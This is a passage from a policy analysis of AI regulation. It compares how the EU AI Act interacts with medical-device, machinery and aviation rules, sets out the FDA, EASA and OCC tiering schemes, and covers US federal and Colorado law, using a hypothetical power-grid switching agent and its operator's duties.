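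The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. It also concerned smoke and waste water, which are easier to measure than unsafe switching proposals. Still, it is strong evidence that auditor capture comes largely from how auditors get their work, and that governments can reduce capture. Neither the AI Act's self-assessment nor the developers' voluntary agreements include random assignment or a common fund.

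The last objection is that audits produce paperwork without safety, and New York City provides some support for it. Since July 2023, employers there who use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation. The city's enforcement was also weak. It
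 reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the New York State Comptroller (2025) reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The case of the French company PIP is worse because its audits did take place. PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland regularly approved its quality system. The certifier focused on documents and announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence before each one. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. EU law on medical devices now also requires certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples of the product.

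These cases are evidence against auditing documents more than against auditing in general. An auditor can learn what the provider intended from the switching agent's risk management file, but can test whether the interlock works by arriving unannounced, earthing a spare line and ordering the agent to energise it.

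## How general AI law and sector rules fit together

An auditor needs a legal power or a contract to inspect without notice, and for many AI systems more than one authority has that legal power. Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and banks had their own tiers, tests and inspectors long before the AI Act, which adds a second risk classification to some of the same products.

Software that looks for tumours in scans falls into one of four classes under EU medical device law, which usually requires an outside body to assess it. From August 2028 it will also be high-risk under the AI Act, so its manufacturer will have two sets of rules on risk management, documentation and monitoring after sale. Both general and sector rules also apply to a European bank's credit-scoring model, because Annex III of the AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use and bank supervisors already examine how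 banks manage their models.

Most of this overlap only costs money, but the two sets of rules can also conflict. Suppose the manufacturer discovers that its software misses a rare tumour. Article 20 of the AI Act requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the product immediately. Device law may require the outside body to approve any significant change to the software first. The manufacturer can comply with both by disabling the software until the change is approved, but the hospital can't use it in the meantime.

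The original AI Act already reduced some of the overlap with sector rules. Manufacturers may build the AI requirements into their existing risk and quality management, and a bank that follows the EU's rules on internal governance meets most of the Act's quality management duty. For medical devices, the Act requires serious incident reports only for violations of fundamental rights, because device law covers injuries.

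### What the EU changed in 2026

In July 2026 the European Union went further, with a different solution for each of three groups of products.

Medical devices, lifts, toys and several other products stay directly under the AI Act. The new Article 2(13) allows limits on specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for these products, on two conditions. The product law must protect people at least as well as the duty in question, and the limit must not reduce the overall protection that the AI Act provides. The Commission must specify which systems and duties the limits cover in delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Parliament or the member states' governments can block.

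The articles that the Commission may limit do not include Article 26, on deployers, or Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports. A hospital that uses the tumour software therefore keeps its own duties, no matter how much the Commission reduces the manufacturer's.

It's hard to predict how much relief there will be. The legislators describe the AI Act in recital 37 as covering risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks, and as complementing product laws "without duplicating them". If that is right, the Commission will find little duplication to remove. The requirements on risk management and technical documentation look like the best candidates for removal, since device law has detailed rules on both. The duty to examine training data for bias is a poor candidate, because device law contains nothing as specific.

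The legislators treated machinery differently by moving the machinery regulation from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, so only a few provisions of the Act still apply directly. The Commission must instead write AI requirements into the machinery regulation. These must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, along with its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show compliance.

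Aviation was already in Section B. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the paragraph that legislators added to seven articles of the civil aviation regulation. When the Commission writes rules under those articles about AI safety components, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements "into account", but the paragraph sets no deadline. This duty is weaker than the one for machinery. The Commission must consider human oversight, for example, but could conclude that existing cockpit rules are enough.

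Suppose one company sells the same person detector for lifts, factory robots and aircraft that taxi by themselves. In the lift, the AI Act applies, except for any requirements the Commission removes. In the robot, the machinery regulation applies, including its own copy of the AI requirements. In the aircraft, the detector has to meet whatever the aviation rules require by then.

None of these solutions covers the switching agent, which isn't part of a regulated product.

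### The arguments over sector rules

The legislators mainly argue that applying two regulations to one machine creates overlaps. Trade associations for machinery and medical technology had pressed for sector rules for the same reason. Supporters can also argue that sector regulators have expertise a general AI authority would have to learn. An aviation inspector, for example, knows what happens to a crew's workload when an autopilot hands back control in bad weather. A separate Commission proposal of December 2025 would move medical devices to Section B as well, though the July regulation left them in Section A.

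Certification bodies and consumer groups have tended to prefer one AI law for all products. Industry members on both sides of the debate have interests beyond safety, since manufacturers pay for assessments and certification bodies sell them.

The critics worry about gaps. The machinery requirements don't have to reflect Article 26, so a factory that runs an AI-controlled robot will have no deployer duties under the AI Act, and its workers will depend on worker safety law for protection. The critics also worry about uneven protection, as with the person detector.

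The third is delay. The Commission's guidelines on combining the two sets of rules are due by 1 August 2027 and its limits for medical devices by 2 August 2027, which leaves manufacturers a year to adapt. The transitional arrangement for outside assessors looks even tighter. According to recital 18, bodies that already assess products under laws such as the one on medical devices may also assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the requirements start. A body that hasn't obtained designation under the AI Act by then would apparently have to stop assessing high-risk AI just as demand rises.

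The case for sector rules seems strong where the danger is physical and the regulator has decades of accident reports. It is weaker for harms such as discrimination, which product safety inspectors have little experience judging. Machinery is therefore a sensible first choice for sector rules. Medical devices are a harder case because a diagnostic tool can work worse for some groups of patients.

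### Medical devices, aviation and banks compared

The table compares three existing schemes. The FDA grades medical devices, and the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has levels for AI in aviation. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, published a framework in November that its examiners may use when they look at a bank's AI (OCC, 2026).

| | FDA | EASA | OCC |
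| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What sets the tier | Intended use and risk (classes I to III) | Authority passed from people to the AI (levels 1 to 3), and how critical the function is | Consequences of failure, power to act, human oversight |
| Error correction | Design and risk controls | Monitoring of operating limits | Tested fallback and recovery |
| Security | Legal duty for connected devices that need FDA review | Assessment of threats specific to AI | Control of access and permissions |
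| Output limits | No general rule | Tests of stability and robustness | Documented list of permitted actions |
| Human confirmation | Varies by device | Varies by level | Varies by consequences |
| Continuous auditing | Reports of injuries and malfunctions, inspections | Data recording, continuing safety assessment | Performance monitoring, internal audit |
| Who checks | FDA, before sale for most devices in classes II and III | EASA or a national authority, before use | The bank, and later OCC examiners |
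| Binding? | Yes | Guidance, with formal specifications proposed in November 2025 | No |

The FDA classifies medical devices by how much regulation is needed to give reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective. Most AI devices are in class II, and manufacturers usually have to show that these devices are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A device's class indicates little about its autonomy. In 2018, for example, the FDA authorised software that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images, and put it in class II.

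Since 2016 US law has excluded some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a device, so the FDA doesn't assign it a class. To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, such as the tumour detector. Unlike Article 73 of the AI Act, the FDA's reporting rules require manufacturers to report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury.

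EASA bases its levels directly on autonomy. At level 1 the AI assists a person, at level 2 it works in a team with a person, and at level 3 it acts with little or no human involvement. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 gives guidance for only the first two levels. On this scale the demand forecaster and the switching adviser would be at level 1, and the agent at level 2 or 3, depending on how far an engineer could still direct it. The evidence required also depends on how critical the function is, so a level 1 tool that helps land an aircraft needs more evidence than one that plans cabin cleaning.

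The OCC also considers what power to act a system has been given. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework allows for both prior approval and supervision. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the choice between them may depend on the consequences, reversibility and volume of the actions, and on the system's autonomy.

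American banks have two sets of guidance on models, and neither is enforceable. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced guidance from 2011. A bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. The guidance covers statistical models such as credit scores. It grades them by inherent risk, exposure, purpose and use, according to Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-moving. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complained that this left banks to sort out agentic AI for themselves.

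The November framework partly fills that gap, but according to Morrison Foerster it sets no enforceable standards either. Fair lending and consumer laws still apply to banks, and the OCC can act against unsafe or unsound practices whatever technology causes them. Many banks will probably prepare for the questions they expect examiners to ask.

None of the three schemes fully requires output invariance. EASA comes closest, because its stability tests check whether small changes in the input cause large changes in the output. One likely reason for the gap is that traditional models in these sectors take measurements and return a number or a category, so their input contains no request to rephrase. The gap matters more for language models, because users can word the same request in different ways.

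### The United States: sector law, voluntary guidance and state rules

The United States has no general law on high-risk AI. Regulators such as the FDA use their existing powers, and the rules on high-impact AI bind only federal agencies.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026) covers AI models rather than their uses. It orders a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to the most capable models. Access can last up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, who may include operators of critical infrastructure.

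Section 3(c) of the order provides only that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing AI, which is how people sometimes describe the order. Section 3(c) doesn't mention rules on use, and another clause preserves the powers agencies have by law. The FDA can therefore still require clearance for a diagnostic tool, and Congress could still pass a licensing law.

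The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the voluntary scheme could miss models if major developers decline to join or if the government defines covered models narrowly. It also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Policy has therefore not been purely voluntary, and a network operator should plan for suddenly losing the model behind its agent.

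For critical infrastructure, NIST is preparing a voluntary profile, meaning a version of its AI risk framework adapted to one field. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a two-page concept note of 7 April, describe what it should cover. Several of their examples resemble the controls for the switching agent:

- robots and vehicles with redundant safety systems and deterministic fail-safe controllers
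- plant monitoring that resists hostile input and detects conditions outside those it was verified for
- optimisation systems that degrade gracefully and alert human supervisors

The note contains no tiers or numerical targets. NIST invited operators and suppliers to join a community that will comment on the work, but no draft profile appears to have come out by early December. NIST is further along with a related document, its security guide for industrial equipment. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) announces a draft revision of that guide, on which NIST took comments until 30 November.

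*Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky published on 3 December 2026, argues that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats that they still struggle with, and warns that fixing the problem later could be prohibitively expensive. The White House holds that overly burdensome regulation stifles innovation. That concern carries some weight for a drafting tool, because the customer who takes the risk also gets the benefit, but less for an electricity network, because its customers can't switch to another one.

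### What became of Colorado's law on high-risk AI

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in May 2024, but it never took effect. Its main features were a duty of reasonable care for developers and deployers, and yearly impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge was pending. On 14 May, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, whose duties start on 1 January 2027.

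The replacement has no "high-risk" class. It covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences decisions about an individual's access to education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists the main duties:

- the developer must give the deployer documentation on intended uses, training data, known limitations and human review
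- the deployer must tell people when they are dealing with such a system
- within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer must explain the system's role in plain language
- the person affected may correct wrong data and ask for meaningful human review
- both companies must keep records for at least three years

The human review comes after the decision and only if the person asks for it, so it isn't human confirmation in the sense used here. It suits a refused loan, which the bank can still grant, but would come too late for a line that has already been energised. The law also doesn't cover the switching agent, because opening a breaker is not a decision about an individual's access to one of the listed services.

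Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. The law also voids contract clauses that require one company to cover another's liability for the other's own discrimination, so Holland & Knight (2026) advise reviewing contracts with AI vendors immediately.

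The detailed rules were still in draft in October. The attorney general's office had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise isn't binding. He asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The timing complaint is reasonable, since companies may not see the final rules until shortly before they apply.

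Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI might also delay the law's start date. But in *A view from DC*, written on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still expected the law to start on 1 January, along with California's new rules on automated decisions under its privacy law. California's bills on AI in infrastructure have died, so neither state will have a special rule for the agent.

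The federal government has been trying to restrain state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 led to a Justice Department task force that challenges them in court, and in March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress override some of them. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, points out that only Congress or a court can displace a state law, and neither had done so by June. Colorado's legislature repealed its own law after months of federal and legal pressure.

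There is no national standard for high-risk AI uses to replace state laws. This weakens the case made by supporters of a single standard, who argue that companies can't reasonably follow fifty different laws. A federal law that overrides state laws too broadly could also stop state utility regulators from setting conditions for AI on local power lines, where they are the main authority.

### The network operator's duties

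If the network operator buys the switching agent and uses it as intended, the operator is a deployer. The table shows where its main duties would come from.

| Duty | In the EU | In the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the provider's instructions and assign trained staff to oversee the agent | AI law, from December 2027 | No general duty |
| Keep the agent's logs | AI law, at least six months | Security standards require some logs on the high-voltage grid |
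| Protect the agent from attackers | Security law | Security standards for the high-voltage grid, state rules for local lines |
| Report a serious failure | AI law, to the provider and the authority; security law, to the cyber authorities | Energy law, for large outages |
| Keep the supply reliable | Energy law | Energy law, federal for the high-voltage grid and state for local lines |
| Protect crews from live lines | Worker safety law | Worker safety law |

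The revised Article 4 of the EU AI Act already requires the operator to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The operator's other duties under the Act may never start if the agent qualifies for the exemption for designs already on the market, which appears to cover deployers as well as providers.

The operator also faces tiers in security law. The EU's cybersecurity code for electricity, adopted in 2024, classes organisations as "high-impact" or "critical-impact" according to how much a cyberattack on them could disrupt cross-border electricity flows. The mandatory American standards, written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), grade control systems as high, medium or low impact. So the same agent could be "high-risk" in a European control room whose operator is not "high-impact",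 and an engineer who reads only one label could apply the wrong controls.

A US worker safety rule that already applies, and doesn't mention AI, may be the best protection for line crews. It forbids anyone to start re-energising a line until the crews have released it and are clear of it, and all protective earths and tags have been removed. The employer must ensure this whether a person or a program operates the breaker. The rule amounts to a binding version of the gateway's most important check.

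For other risks, no one is clearly responsible. In the United States, NERC's standards exclude local distribution, which makes up most of a city's network. A state regulator could require evidence of the agent's 0.5% error rate before the operator connects the agent, but without such a rule, nobody has to measure that rate. The vendor's duties come mainly from its contract and from general liability law, which usually applies only after someone suffers harm.

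In both places, it is also unclear who should test how several agents behave together. Suppose two neighbouring operators each use an agent that is allowed to shift up to 30 megawatts onto a shared 50-megawatt cable. Each agent can pass every test within its own limit, but together they can overload the cable by 10 megawatts. Under energy law, neighbouring operators are generally expected to coordinate, but under the AI Act each provider assesses its own system and might not know that the other agent exists.

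Pendleton and colleagues describe another dependency, between AI and the infrastructure that supports it. AI helps run the electricity network, and the data centres that run the AI need electricity. If the agent's language model runs in a data centre on the same network, a long blackout could shut down the agent just when the operator needs it to restore supply. The data centre's owner is responsible for backup power, the agent's provider for the agent's robustness, and the operator for restoring supply. But the operator may not know which data centre its agent depends on unless it asked before signing the contract.
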